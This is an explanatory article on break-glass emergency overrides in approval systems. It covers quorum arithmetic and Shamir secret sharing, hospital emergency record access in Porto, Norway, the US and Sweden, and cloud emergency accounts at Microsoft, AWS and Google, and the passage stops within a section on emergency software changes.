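# Break-glass emergency overrides in multi-party approval systems

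## What an emergency override is and why approval systems keep one

A break-glass override is a pre-arranged way to act without the normal approval in an emergency, and it leaves a record for later review. Hospitals have them so that doctors can open restricted patient records, and cloud companies have them so that engineers can repair systems that have locked them out. US law gives the Federal Reserve a version for emergency lending. Designers of controls for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools and choosing some of their own steps, have begun to include overrides too.

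Normal approval often requires a quorum, written k of n, meaning that at least k of n named people must approve an action. Dual control is a quorum of two, so no one person can complete the action alone. Other systems use a written policy instead of votes to determine who may see or do what, and an override in those systems sets the policy aside.

A quorum can be enforced by procedure or by mathematics. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, they would need 462 locks and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method instead uses a curve. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. The secret, such as a safe combination, is the height of the curve at zero, and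 each of n people gets one other point on it. Any k of them can reconstruct the curve and read off the secret, while k − 1 of them learn nothing, because every possible secret fits their points equally well. A 3-of-5 scheme therefore still works after any two pieces are lost, and a thief with two pieces learns nothing about the secret.

The name "break-glass" comes from fire alarms. Brucker and Petritsch (2009), in *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, trace it to alarms with a glass cover that a person must break to set them off. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter on access control by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, engineers at Google, points to the instruction printed on the alarm. The glass makes a careless press unlikely and, once broken, shows that someone pressed the button, but it doesn't stop anyone from pressing it. A 2013 post on a health-care security blog,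 *healthcare fail open vs fail closed*, gives the alarm button and the extinguisher behind glass as examples of failing open, which means allowing during a failure what the system normally refuses.

### Two failures and their arithmetic

An approval system can fail because its approvers can't be reached. If it has a way around them, it can also fail because one person misuses the bypass. In remarks quoted by Security Magazine, Vassilev, of the US standards institute NIST, named both dangers, saying that a person who holds all the authority can become corrupt, fall ill or go on vacation. Shamir made the point with company checks. If every executive has a copy of the signing key, the arrangement is "convenient but easy to misuse". If all of them must cooperate to sign each check, it is safe but inconvenient, and any one executive can paralyze the company by refusing.

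Suppose an action needs approval from any three of five people, each reachable at a given moment with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The quorum fails when none, one or two of them can be reached, which has a probability of 0.24% + 2.84% + 13.23%, or 16.3%. An emergency path that any one of the five may use fails only when none of them can be reached, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or 0.24%.

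Theft, by contrast, is easier when fewer credentials (passwords, keys or cards) are required. If a thief obtains each person's credential with probability 0.02, again independently, the chance of getting the three or more needed for the quorum is 0.008%. The emergency path requires only one, and the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. The same calculations for a quorum of two give results in between.

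| Approvals the rule asks for, out of five | Chance that too few people answer | Chance that a thief can act alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.3% | 0.008% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 0.38% |
| 1 | 0.24% | 9.6% |

A system that offers both the quorum and the one-person emergency path has a theft figure of 9.6%, the same as the one-person path alone, because a thief with a single credential will use the emergency path and bypass the quorum.

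Over a period with one emergency and the theft risk above, the one-person path lowers the chance of a blocked emergency by about 16 percentage points and raises the chance of theft by about 9.6 points. It is still worthwhile if a theft does less than roughly 1.7 times as much harm as a blocked emergency. This estimate leaves out insiders who misuse their own credentials, which would make the path less worthwhile, and any later review, which would make it more so.

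These figures are too optimistic because they assume that each approver is compromised or unreachable independently of the others. Barrett and colleagues observe that in a large organization all the approvers tend to use the same centrally managed workstations, so an attacker who can compromise one can probably compromise several. If there were a 1% chance of such a fleet-wide compromise, the thief's chance of passing the quorum would rise from 0.008% to about 1%. Similarly, a storm or network outage that cuts off one approver will often cut off the others, and it may well be the emergency itself.

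Unreachable colleagues are only one reason to keep an override. The approval system itself can break. Barrett and colleagues describe a bad update that makes a system refuse legitimate requests on a large scale, so engineers need a way around it to fix it. In US health care, the HIPAA security rules require an emergency access procedure, according to the University at Buffalo's *Emergency Access Procedure Policy (UBIT HIPAA)*. Where no official override exists, staff tend to find an unofficial one. Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, in *How to break access control in a controlled manner*, noticed that health professionals could already walk into the medical-records room and read whatever was there, and the only check was the chance that somebody would see them and grow suspicious. An override that records the user's name is an improvement on that.

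### Four forms

Most overrides take one of four forms, which differ in what has to be working when the emergency comes.

A self-declared override is one that logged-in users grant themselves after a warning, usually by giving a reason. *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare* describes staff who see that they lack authority to view the information but may go ahead in an emergency, knowing that they will have to justify it later. Ferreira and colleagues, who designed such an override for a hospital in Porto, summed up their aim as "maximum freedom" of access together with "maximum responsibility" for exceptional acts. Because it requires a login, this kind of override cannot be used when the sign-in system is down.

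An emergency account is a sealed, highly privileged account for times when normal sign-in or approval fails. *Break-Glass* (2004), a white paper by the medical-equipment trade bodies' Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee, gives the same purpose. Brucker and Petritsch list the usual steps. Administrators create the accounts in advance, while there is time to think about their permissions, and distribute the sign-in details on a printed page, a smart card or a token, sometimes inside a glass cabinet. They monitor use and clean up afterwards.

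Such accounts commonly carry standing access, which is permission a person holds all the time without having to ask or give a reason. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) calls the practice fundamentally flawed and proposes emergency accounts that have no permissions of their own and can only request temporary access, which several people must approve. This closes the weak path in the example above but brings back the failure the override was meant to prevent. If the request goes to the same five people under the same 3-of-5 rule, it also fails 16.3% of the time. The proposal suits emergencies in which colleagues are available but ordinary permissions are too narrow, and helps much less when nobody answers.

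A reduced quorum requires fewer approvers, or a shorter wait, than the normal rule. The Federal Reserve Board's *Rules of Organization* (2017) set the ordinary quorum at four members, or all current members if three or fewer are in office. For emergency lending, the U.S. Code allows as few as two members to act. They must be unanimous, every available member must take part, and they must have failed to contact the others by all available means. Requiring unanimity and a stated cause restores some of the safety lost by having fewer approvers. Based on the figures in the table, going from three approvals to two leaves a theft risk about 25 times smaller than the one-person path would.

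The last form is the waiver, a senior official's decision to skip a required approval, usually because the matter is urgent. It needs no special account because the power comes with the office. The Federal Reserve's delegation rules, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), contain something close to a waiver. The Chair alone decides when an emergency exists, and therefore whether emergency rules apply, or the Vice Chair does if the Chair cannot. Other members still have to vote, which a full waiver would not require.

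An approval system can let one person act alone routinely, without an override. Shamir showed how to give a company's president three pieces of a signing key, each vice-president two and each executive one, so that any three executives can sign a check together and the president can sign alone. The president's signature isn't marked as exceptional, and the president doesn't have to give a reason for it. The president therefore has standing access, while everyone else needs a quorum.

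### Stopping, reading and releasing

Some break-glass panels unlock a door in an emergency, and others lock it. Paxton (2019), a maker of door-access equipment, describes a switch that cuts the power to a magnetic lock so that the door opens. The University of Manchester's *Fire Safety* (2007) circular tells staff that the small green boxes on campus do this when a lock has failed shut. In 2009, after shootings at other universities, Western Connecticut State University (2017) began fitting classrooms with a device that locks the door against entry when its glass is broken. The device also disables the card reader and silently alerts the campus police, and people inside can still leave.

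In a false alarm, the released door admits whoever was waiting outside, while the locked classroom keeps some people out until an officer arrives. An override that stops something is usually safer in one person's hands than one that releases or changes something, because the harm from a stop mostly ends when someone lifts it, whereas nobody can call back a payment, a dose of medicine or a deletion. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three people can approve and three can block by refusing. A one-person stop lowers the number needed to block to one and leaves the number needed to approve at three. The 9.6% is then the chance that a thief can cause an unwanted halt, not the chance that a thief can move the money.

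Halting a system can itself do grave harm if the system is a ventilator or a payment network. An official who can stop everything, repeatedly and without limit, also has the paralyzing veto that Shamir warned about.

Reading, like stopping, leaves the system as it was. Brucker and Petritsch rely on this in an example emergency policy that lets every user read any medical record, for instance to check a patient's medication, but lets only the record's owner update or delete it. However, disclosure cannot be undone. In Barrett and colleagues' example risk table, reading sensitive data is medium to high risk and writing it is medium risk, while both are high risk for highly sensitive data. So reading is safer than writing when the concern is damage to the data, but not when the concern is disclosure. A one-person override for reading is easiest to defend when it opens one patient's file, and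 hard to defend when it lets someone copy the whole archive.

### The life of an override

An override passes through nine stages: eligibility, trigger, warning, grant, expiry, record, alert, review and reset. Weak designs usually lack one or two of these stages.

Eligibility is decided long before any emergency. HealtheConnections' *Break the Glass Emergency Access FAQs* (2024), from a health-record exchange in New York State, limit access to organizations that routinely manage medical emergencies. Barrett and colleagues would confine the power to the engineers responsible for keeping the service running, and for some network controls to particular rooms with extra physical security. In the worked example, cutting the number of people who hold the one-person path from five to two lowers the theft risk from 9.6% to 4.0%, but raises the chance that no holder answers from 0.24% to 9%.

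The trigger is the event that makes using the override legitimate. HealtheConnections requires that a patient need immediate medical attention and that seeking consent could cause a delay that increases the risk to life or health. A reviewer can later check such conditions against the facts, which is much harder with a single word such as "urgent". The warning comes next and tells users that they are about to exceed their normal access, as the screen in the Porto hospital did before prompting for a reason. It also shows doctors that the system is withholding information, which they would otherwise have no reason to request.

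Designers disagree about how much access an emergency override should grant. Barrett and colleagues define a breakglass mechanism as one that bypasses the authorization system completely, because its purpose is recovery from unforeseen circumstances. Brucker and Petritsch rank several emergency policies by how far they depart from the normal one, and their system grants the request under the active policy that departs least. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes the narrowest grant of the three, releasing only the smallest set of clinical records relevant to the emergency that the system infers. A narrower grant gives a thief less access, but it requires the designer to predict more accurately what future emergencies will require. Automatic expiry, for example at the end of an on-call shift, limits the damage if a grant is too broad, because the access can't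 become permanent when someone forgets to withdraw it.

Barrett and colleagues point out that a log entry showing that an engineer opened a session with a powerful tool does not reveal what the engineer did in it. They prefer logs of single actions, each tied to a ticket or case number that a program can check, because free-text reasons are hard to check automatically. An alert reaches another person without anyone having to look at the log. At the University of Nebraska Medical Center, the compliance officer receives a notice whenever someone breaks the glass, according to the center's training material. Ferreira and colleagues worried that managers might get so many notices that they would stop reading them.

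Retrospective review, a check afterward of whether an override was justified, needs a reviewer who understands the work. Google typically has the user's own team do it, sometimes in a weekly meeting, because colleagues can spot a request for something the person did not need. A central group looks for outside attackers, whose traces may be spread across several teams. UNMC tells its coordinators that screening for a psychiatric history is not an adequate reason for an override. If someone has breached confidentiality, the patient learns who looked, what they looked at and on what date. Expecting this review and disclosure may also deter misuse.

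After someone uses an emergency account, administrators clean up and reset the override. Under Shamir's scheme, they can also issue new pieces of the same secret that don't combine with pieces stolen earlier. Barrett and colleagues also recommend regular testing, and they treat repeated use of the override for the same task as a sign that the normal system lacks a safe way to do it.

### What later evidence can show

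Written designs show what an organization intended but seldom whether the design works. ONC's *Emergency access* (2024), the US federal test method for health-record software, accepts the developer's own attestation that a product meets the requirement, and Ferreira and colleagues published their design before the hospital had fully put it into use. Hospital logs and audits count real uses, but they don't show whether the reason a user typed was true, and they have no entry for an emergency in which nobody dared to use the override. Formal models and proofs hold only under their assumptions, which may not cover the override. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, explicitly leaves its human emergency path out of its main theorem. Incident reports describe actual misuse in detail, but only misuse that someone discovered and chose to publish, so they can't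 be used to estimate how often misuse happens. Case histories can follow an override for years as it widens, meaning that more people may use it, or that it may be used for more purposes, for longer, or with less review. They cannot establish what would have happened without the incident that preceded the widening. Tests on AI agents can be repeated many times under known conditions, but the emergencies are mostly simulated, and newer models soon replace the ones tested.

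## How hospitals design, log and review emergency access

When it is unclear whether someone has the right to make a request, a hospital's record system usually grants it, whereas the controls of a railway, a nuclear plant or a bank refuse it. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, takes this contrast from a 2009 doctoral thesis by Røstad and reports broad agreement in the literature that patient safety outweighs privacy where the two conflict.

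### When in doubt, allow

The difference comes from how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the chance that a request is genuine, R the harm of refusing a genuine request, and D the harm of granting an improper one. Granting does less expected harm than refusing when pR > (1 − p)D, which means p > D/(R + D). If wrongly refusing a doctor is fifty times as harmful as wrongly letting someone read a file, the system should admit anyone with more than about a 2% chance of having a good reason, and nearly every logged-in member of staff will meet that threshold. If an improper command to a reactor does a thousand times the harm of delaying a genuine one, the threshold is about 99.9%.

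These ratios are invented, and the first holds only when someone needs the information soon. Refusing a colleague who wants to look something up for next week does little harm, so the threshold rises. Improper reading of records can also harm care. Hystad points out that patients who fear misuse may keep relevant facts from their doctors, which makes wrong treatment more likely.

A hospital cannot list in advance everyone who will legitimately need a patient's file. Doctors revise a diagnosis several times, patients move between departments, and each move brings in new staff. The hospital can give many people wide standing access, but then unusual access looks the same as routine access. Or it can keep normal access narrower and let staff override a refusal.

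### The Porto design, step by step

At Hospital S. João in Porto, more than 500 doctors a day used a system that gathered records from departments across the hospital. The hospital's security commission let doctors read every patient's records, except especially sensitive information such as HIV or cancer results, which only specially appointed doctors could open. Nurses were to read the records of their own department's patients, and administrative staff had no access. The commission also required an override, mainly for emergencies and system errors, that would warn users beforehand and notify their superiors.

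Ferreira and colleagues turned that requirement into six steps:

1. A logged-in doctor searches for a patient by file number.
2. The system checks the doctor's profile and department and finds no right to the information.
3. The refusal comes with a warning. The doctor can still get in by breaking the glass, but the system will record everything he or she does.
4. The screen freezes until the doctor accepts or declines. A doctor who accepts must also choose a reason.
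5. The system looks up the doctor's superiors in a table of the department's hierarchy and notifies them.
6. The system automatically records the notices and the doctor's actions.

Nobody approves the access, and the superior learns of it only afterward. The design relies on non-repudiation, meaning evidence good enough that the doctor cannot plausibly deny the act later. The team did not claim the idea as its own and cited the 2004 white paper by the medical-equipment trade bodies among earlier work. It considered two things new: fitting an override into an access policy that the hospital already used, and letting the health professionals who would use the override define its features.

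The fifth step is the most fragile. Hospital staff often change roles and departments, so the team expected that keeping the table of superiors current would be hard. An outdated entry sends the notice to someone who can't judge it. The team also worried that managers would get too many notices to check. If each of the 500 doctors broke the glass once a week and twenty heads of department shared the notices equally, each head would get five per working day. At five minutes per notice, that would take 25 minutes. If each doctor broke the glass once a day, each head would need more than two hours a day for the checks and probably wouldn't keep them up.

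How often staff need the override depends mostly on how narrow their normal access is. Doctors in Porto could already read nearly everything, so they would seldom need it. Nurses, who had not yet started using the system, would probably need it whenever a patient arrived from another ward before the registration was updated. Ferreira and colleagues left open whether the override should be available to everyone regardless of role, and how disciplinary measures should match the seriousness of a breach. They wanted the hospital to test the override properly before wider use and to keep its use to a minimum, with good justification for each case.

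### Norway's three levels

Norwegian hospitals have a middle level between normal access and the emergency override. Hystad describes how the three levels work in DIPS, the record system from the country's largest supplier to hospitals.

Staff normally get access to a patient's record because of a decision about treatment, and a job title alone is not enough. Hystad gives an example from the national standard for electronic records, in which a surgeon operates on a patient and records that the patient should return in a year. At the check-up, that recorded decision gives whichever doctor carries it out access to the necessary information. If the patient has required staff to ask for consent first, the doctor must obtain it. In DIPS, a planned appointment, a stay on the ward or a place on the operating list also opens the file automatically to the staff concerned.

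When no such link exists, staff can activate access themselves by picking a reason from a list. DIPS calls this green-light access and provides 15 standard reasons, including research, teaching, an inquiry from a relative and follow-up work. Each hospital decides which staff may use which reasons. This level is for lawful, ordinary needs that the automatic rules don't cover.

To use the emergency right, or blue-light access, the user must type a reason in free text. It generally opens all the patient's medical data, although a hospital can hold back some types of document and decide which psychiatric notes staff on other wards may see. Hystad, again drawing on Røstad, lists further safeguards common in record systems. Users may have to retype their password, open one part of the file at a time and accept a time limit. The emergency right is based on the legal principle of necessity, under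 which a person goes unpunished for a forbidden act if the circumstances required it.

Normen is the Norwegian health sector's code of conduct for information security. Its fact sheet for hospitals and other care providers, *Access control* (2015), allows an organization to let authorized users grant themselves emergency access if it has procedures for doing so. Users must document their justification, and the organization must follow up each use as a nonconformity, like any other departure from its rules, even when the access was clearly justified. Users can also open information that the patient has asked to keep closed if the danger to the patient's life and health is serious enough.

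The follow-up rule covers the emergency right but not green-light access, which staff use far more often. Someone who wanted to avoid attention could pick a false reason from the list. To guard against this, the national standard requires record systems to produce reports that could expose a person who opened a file by inventing a treatment decision. Normen also requires that hospitals can easily analyze their logs with software, but Hystad observes that it does not define "easily" or specify what the software must do.

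Røstad regarded all exceptions as a poor solution for security, because the hospital loses control over where information goes, and preferred to write recurring needs into the normal rules. But each need added to those rules gives somebody more standing access. When the Sørlandet hospital trust introduced treatment-based access in 2012, it gave staff wider normal access than it had first wanted, partly because staff found the exceptions cumbersome.

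### What US law requires

US federal rules specify far less of the design. eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, part of the current security rules under HIPAA, the US health-information law, requires hospitals and other organizations that hold electronic health records to establish "procedures for obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency" and use them as needed. They must also give each user a unique identifier and have some means of recording and examining activity. The text does not define an emergency or mention warning screens, stated reasons or expiry of the emergency access. A hospital could probably meet the emergency requirement with a self-declared override, a sealed emergency account or, for a power cut, a plan that relies on printed copies.

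In January 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed a stricter version, *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). It would require the procedures to be "written and technical", which seems to rule out a plan that exists only on paper. Organizations would have to test how well the procedures work at least every 12 months, and sooner if their systems or operations change. They would also have to separate administrators' privileged identities from ordinary user identities.

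None of this is in force. *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that HHS moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work as a long-term action. National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* (2026) describes a separate rule that rewrites parts of HIPAA's privacy rules but leaves the security proposal pending.

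Some American hospitals put a break-glass screen in front of the records of all their employees and the employees' close relatives, to discourage colleagues from looking. According to *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*, an American Medical Association page that corrects regulatory myths, HIPAA's privacy rule does not specifically require this, but it does require reasonable steps to ensure that people see patient information only when they need it to provide care or services. The association recommends the extra screen only for employees who ask for it, because applying it to everyone takes up clinicians' time. It also advises hospitals to consider state law and the federal restrictions on behavioral-health and substance-use records.

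In Porto, breaking the glass lets a doctor open a record after the system has refused access. On an employee's record, breaking the glass is an extra step before staff can open a record they could otherwise have opened directly. A hospital that logs both as "break the glass" will count emergencies together with the ordinary treatment of colleagues, so its total will be a poor measure of either.

### What the log must contain

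HL7 International, which writes standards for health-record software, includes an *Extraordinary User Access (Break the Glass) Security Audit Trigger* (2025) in a working version of its model for record systems. The trigger requires the software to log every successful use of extraordinary access. Each entry must give the organization, system, event, date and time, network address and rationale, and the user's identity "if known".

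That last condition allows shared emergency accounts, where the log may show only that somebody used the account. Such an entry cannot support the non-repudiation that the Porto design depends on. The requirement also covers only successful access, so the log need not include a doctor who reads the warning and turns back. A cluster of such cases might reveal a ward where the warning deters people who really need access.

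Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, has a checklist for reviewing logs, *Systematic follow-ups of logs*, last updated in April 2021. Under this checklist, logs must show the care unit, the time, the patient, the person who accessed the data and what that person did with it, such as reading, altering, copying or printing it. HL7's list for break-glass events omits the patient, though another part of its model may supply it, and the Swedish list omits the reason for access. A reviewer needs both the patient and the reason, because a reason such as "unconscious on arrival" can be checked only against a particular patient's notes.

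### Who reviews, and how soon

Swedish care providers must write down how they choose log entries for checking. IMY suggests combining systematic selection with some randomness. The systematic part could include openings at unusual hours, records of children or well-known people, and cases where someone has forced a block. To see why the mixture is useful, suppose a hospital's staff open records 100,000 times a month and it can check 1,000 of those openings. If it picks them all at random, an employee who improperly opens ten records has a 9.6% chance of having at least one of them checked. If 200 of the openings were forced, and the hospital checks all of those and picks the other 800 at random, the chance for an employee who used ordinary access for all ten falls only to 7.7%. Actual detection rates would be lower, because a reviewer may not recognize misuse in an entry.

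IMY sets no number of entries to check and no interval. It reasons that the right amount depends on the size of the provider, the number of patients and staff, and how well the provider selects entries. Providers must document their checks so that they can later evaluate the procedure itself. The other rules and designs leave similar gaps:

| Rules or design | Does the user have to give a reason? | Who reviews | How soon |
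|---|---|---|---|
| Porto, 2006 | Yes, chosen on screen | The user's superior | Automatic notice, but no deadline for reading it |
| Norway's code | Yes, documented | Not named | No deadline |
| US rules in force | Not specified | Not named | "Regularly" |
| US rules as proposed | Not specified | Not named | "As often as reasonable and appropriate" |
| Sweden's checklist | Not specified | Not named | The care provider decides |

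In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires organizations to have procedures for regularly reviewing audit logs and access reports. The HHS proposal would also require them to put the frequency of review in writing and document each review. It would give organizations one hour to end a departing employee's access, 72 hours to restore critical systems after a loss and 15 days to patch a critical flaw, but it would let them choose how often to review logs. A hospital that reviews every override the next morning and one that samples a few each quarter could both claim to comply.

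Local policy therefore has to specify who reviews each access. The Porto team chose the superior of the person who used the override. The superior knows the department's work but may be inclined to excuse a valued colleague, or may have told the colleague to look. The American Medical Association describes an arrangement in which designated security or compliance staff monitor each access. They are more independent but may have to ask a clinician whether the stated reason makes medical sense.

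The review interval affects which misuse a reviewer can catch. Only a quick check can interrupt someone copying hundreds of files overnight. Someone who opens a former partner's record every few months, with a plausible reason each time, stands out only when a reviewer looks at a year's entries together.

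## Emergency accounts, emergency changes and reduced quorums in cloud operations and finance

Most hospital overrides are for people who have already signed in. In cloud operations, the emergency is often that nobody can sign in, or that the people who must approve an action have left the company. The override then has to work without the normal sign-in and approval systems, and it usually gives far broader access than a hospital override for one patient's file.

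### The US control catalogue

NIST, the national standards institute, publishes SP 800-53, the general US catalogue of security and privacy controls. Many entries contain blanks for each organization to fill in, such as the list of commands that need two people.

In its entry on dual control, which it calls dual authorization, NIST tells organizations to require two authorized people for the privileged commands or other actions they have listed. Separate entries apply the same requirement to destroying backups and wiping storage media. NIST describes the control as protection against insiders and suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion less likely.

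NIST has changed its advice on dual authorization in emergencies. The security company Tenable reproduces an older wording, under which organizations do not require dual authorization when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. The current text asks organizations to consider the risk that dual authorization creates in such cases. For example, if a chemical plant normally requires two operators to move a valve, under the old wording one operator could move it whenever the danger was immediate. Under the current wording, the plant has to weigh each action, and it could let one operator close the valve in an emergency while still requiring two to reopen it.

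Another NIST entry covers the audited override, which bypasses automated access controls and leaves an audit record. NIST's examples of when an organization may need one are a threat to human life and an event that threatens its ability to carry out critical work. The organization must write down when the override may be used and which roles may use it. An older wording, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-3*, requires only the first of these, so an organization could define the emergency carefully and still let anyone use the override.

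NIST and the cloud companies use "emergency account" to mean different things. NIST means a short-term account that an organization creates quickly during a crisis, perhaps skipping the usual authorization. Its catalogue calls for software to disable or remove these accounts after a set period, because administrators may otherwise do it only when convenient. The sealed accounts that cloud companies recommend are closer to what NIST calls accounts of last resort, which remain available and have no automatic end date.

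Mixing up the two can disable the override. NIST also has a control for switching off accounts that nobody has used for some time, and a last-resort account is unused almost by definition. An administrator who applied this control to every account would switch off the one the company needs when everything else fails. NIST lists emergency and shared accounts among the types that an organization may wish to prohibit because of their higher risk.

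### Microsoft: two accounts and separate safes

Microsoft recommends that customers of Entra ID, the service that controls who can sign in to their Microsoft systems, keep at least two emergency accounts, each with the powerful role of Global Administrator. It also recommends that these accounts exist only in Microsoft's cloud and not depend on the customer's own sign-in servers, which may have failed.

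One of the emergencies on Microsoft's list is caused by the approval system itself. A careful company may decide that no administrator should have standing access, so each one is only eligible for the role and needs someone's approval to activate it. If the company has named no approvers, or has deleted the ones it named, the active administrators become the approvers by default. If no administrator is active, nobody can approve an activation, and the company is locked out of administering its own systems.

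Microsoft therefore tells customers to give the emergency accounts the role permanently and to exempt them from any Conditional Access policy that could block them. These policies are the customer's own sign-in rules, such as requiring administrators to use an approved device. That rule could lock out the emergency account if the device-checking service fails. For the same reason, the credential must not expire or be removed by automatic cleanup.

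The exemption doesn't extend to Microsoft's own requirements. The security firm NVISO (2024) warned in September that from October 15 Microsoft would require multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password, from everyone signing in to its main administration websites, including with emergency accounts. A company that kept only a printed password in an envelope therefore had to set up another sign-in method or risk being unable to use the account. Microsoft now recommends a passkey or a digital certificate, and advises using a different method from the one on the administrators' normal accounts so that one fault does not disable both.

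The company should keep the security keys or smartcards in fireproof safes in separate places known only to authorized users. The accounts normally aren't assigned to a particular person or linked to any employee's phone. Microsoft also allows individual emergency accounts, which make it clear who acted and can be used remotely. With a shared account, the sign-in log names only the account, so a reviewer must also find out who opened the safe. *Enterprise users*, part of a design blueprint from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), exempts break-glass accounts from its rule against user accounts with shared passwords, but asks for close monitoring and strict control of the credentials.

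Every sign-in to an emergency account should set off an alert. In Microsoft's sample setup, a program searches the sign-in log for these accounts at an interval the customer chooses and raises an alert of the highest severity if it finds any entry. If the search runs hourly, an intruder may have an hour before anyone is notified. The alert can go out by email, text message, push notification or phone call. A text message is safer than email if the company's email depends on the same sign-in service.

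After an alert, a review team decides whether the sign-in was a drill, a real emergency in which no administrator could use a regular account, or misuse. The team can check a claimed emergency fairly easily, because an administrator's sign-in with a regular account during the same hour would contradict it. The team then compares the logged actions with the purpose of the access.

Staff should run drills at least every 90 days and after changes in IT staff. They sign in to the emergency account, perform an administrative task and confirm that the alert goes off. They also update the list of authorized people and check that nobody has registered a personal phone to the account. The combinations of safes have to change regularly and whenever someone who knew them leaves. Microsoft tells customers to warn the monitoring staff beforehand, which avoids a false alarm, but the drill then does not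 test how those staff would react to an unexpected sign-in.

Frequent drills make it much less likely that an emergency account is out of order when needed. Suppose each account develops a hidden fault once every three years on average, and only a drill reveals it. With drills every 90 days, an account is out of order about 4% of the time, and both accounts are out of order about 0.2% of the time. With yearly drills, those figures rise to 15% and 2.9%. These figures hold only if the faults are independent. If an automatic cleanup deleted both accounts, the second would provide no protection.

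### Amazon: a separate account and a declared emergency

At AWS, Amazon's cloud business, an "account" is a container for a customer's systems, users and permissions, and a large customer may have hundreds. AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* recommends keeping one account only for emergencies. The customer sets it up in advance, along with an emergency role in each account that holds its working systems, because the AWS functions that create users and roles may be down in an emergency. The customer also adds rules that stop anyone in the working accounts from deleting or changing the emergency roles.

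An administrator using this path signs in to the emergency account with a password and a token, switches to an emergency role there, and then switches to the emergency role in the account that needs repair. AWS gives the example of a customer whose identity provider, the service through which its staff normally sign in, fails for four hours. Traffic rises unexpectedly during the failure, and someone has to raise the limit on the number of servers.

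AWS offers two ways to hold the credentials. A customer can create a separate user for each emergency administrator, as few as possible, so that the log shows who signed in. But it must then protect several long-lived passwords and tokens. It can instead use the account's root user, which has full control of the account, and keep the password in a secure digital vault. This leaves only one set of credentials to protect, but several people can use it, so an auditor has to consult the vault's log to see who took out the password. AWS's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* lists using the root account for incident response as a common mistake. This is consistent with the second option if the root user belongs to the otherwise empty emergency account, but named users still leave better evidence of who signed in.

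Unlike Microsoft, AWS recommends a separate procedure for each kind of failure:

- If the identity provider is down, a small group of administrators uses the emergency account directly.
- If the link between the provider and AWS is broken, for instance because a certificate has expired, identity administrators get access only to what they need to repair the link.
- If AWS's own sign-in service is down, the customer connects its identity provider straight to the emergency account.

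For the last case, the customer prepares emergency groups with no members, so nobody has standing access through them. In AWS's *Emergency failover process*, an administrator turns on the direct connection, staff ask by email or chat to join a group, and those the administrator adds can sign in and choose a role. This procedure needs a working identity provider and a reachable administrator, so it would not help in the first case. AWS argues that specific procedures also reduce the temptation to use one general emergency route for everything.

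The customer should confirm that there is an emergency before anyone uses a procedure. Identity administrators might check the main and standby providers, for example, and declare an emergency only if both are down. Monitoring software compares activity in the emergency account with the list of current declared incidents and notifies the security team when the two do not match. Staff therefore get fewer alerts than under Microsoft's rule, which reports every sign-in. However, someone who misuses the account during a genuine outage may set off no alarm, and a person with the power to declare incidents can declare a false one before misusing the account.

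AWS also calls for approval from a colleague or manager, day and night, with substitutes if the first approvers do not answer. Requests should then move up the management chain "until approved". Read literally, this would let a requester who is refused try the next manager. A customer's own procedure should state that a request moves up only when an approver does not answer. The customer should log both failed and successful attempts, and test the procedures periodically during incident simulations and disaster-recovery exercises, though AWS gives no interval.

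### Google: credentials that outlast the outage

Google's normal network design doesn't give anyone extra access based on their location. Barrett and colleagues advise that the override for such a design should work only from specific, physically secured locations, which they call panic rooms, and they acknowledge the irony of making the override depend on location.

The recovery chapter of Google's book on secure and reliable systems covers emergency credentials, which cannot come from the usual single sign-on service because that service may be down. Security engineers normally prefer credentials that expire quickly, since a stolen one soon stops working. In a long outage, though, these credentials may expire before anyone repairs the service that renews them.

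Suppose emergency credentials last seven days and engineers renew them every Monday. When an outage starts, the credentials could have anywhere from zero to seven days left, so a three-day outage would outlast them in three cases out of seven. A ten-day credential, still renewed every Monday, always has at least three days left, but a thief who steals a fresh one can use it for ten days instead of seven. In general, the lifetime must be at least the renewal interval plus the longest outage the company expects.

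Other parts of an approval system face the same choice during an outage. If servers check a central database for withdrawn credentials and the database goes down, they can refuse everyone or let everyone in. Google warns that letting everyone in gives an attacker a reason to cause the outage, since withdrawn credentials would work again. It suggests that each server instead keep a recent copy of the list of withdrawn credentials and use it until the database returns. Any override that starts automatically when a service fails has a similar weakness, because anyone who can make the service fail can also start the override.

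Google also plans for human error. Under stress, staff may be unable to follow an unfamiliar procedure even when the technology works. Google therefore added an emergency mode to extensions for Chrome, the browser its engineers already use for remote access, so that little changes for them in a crisis. It recommends mandatory exercises at set intervals, with reminders from the team leader, who may excuse anyone who regularly does equivalent work. Responders also need a way to communicate that does not depend on the failed systems, since the normal chat service may be down or an attacker may be reading it.

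Breakglass at Google can still involve two people. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a second person's approval for broad access can serve as the emergency mechanism for unusual tasks that have no procedure of their own. This keeps dual control but removes the limits on what the two people may do. It works when a system is broken but colleagues are available, which is probably the usual situation at a company with engineers on call around the clock.

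### Emergency changes to live systems

Engineers also need overrides for the software change process. Normally another engineer reviews the code, and automated tools then build, test and release it. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, a new settings file for a fleet of web servers goes first to a small test group, or canary set. The tools check that those servers are healthy before gradually sending the file to the rest. Google Cloud describes a company rule called Binary Authorization for Borg, which requires code to meet certain standards before it can access user data. The rule makes it harder for an employee acting alone to write a program that accesses that data.

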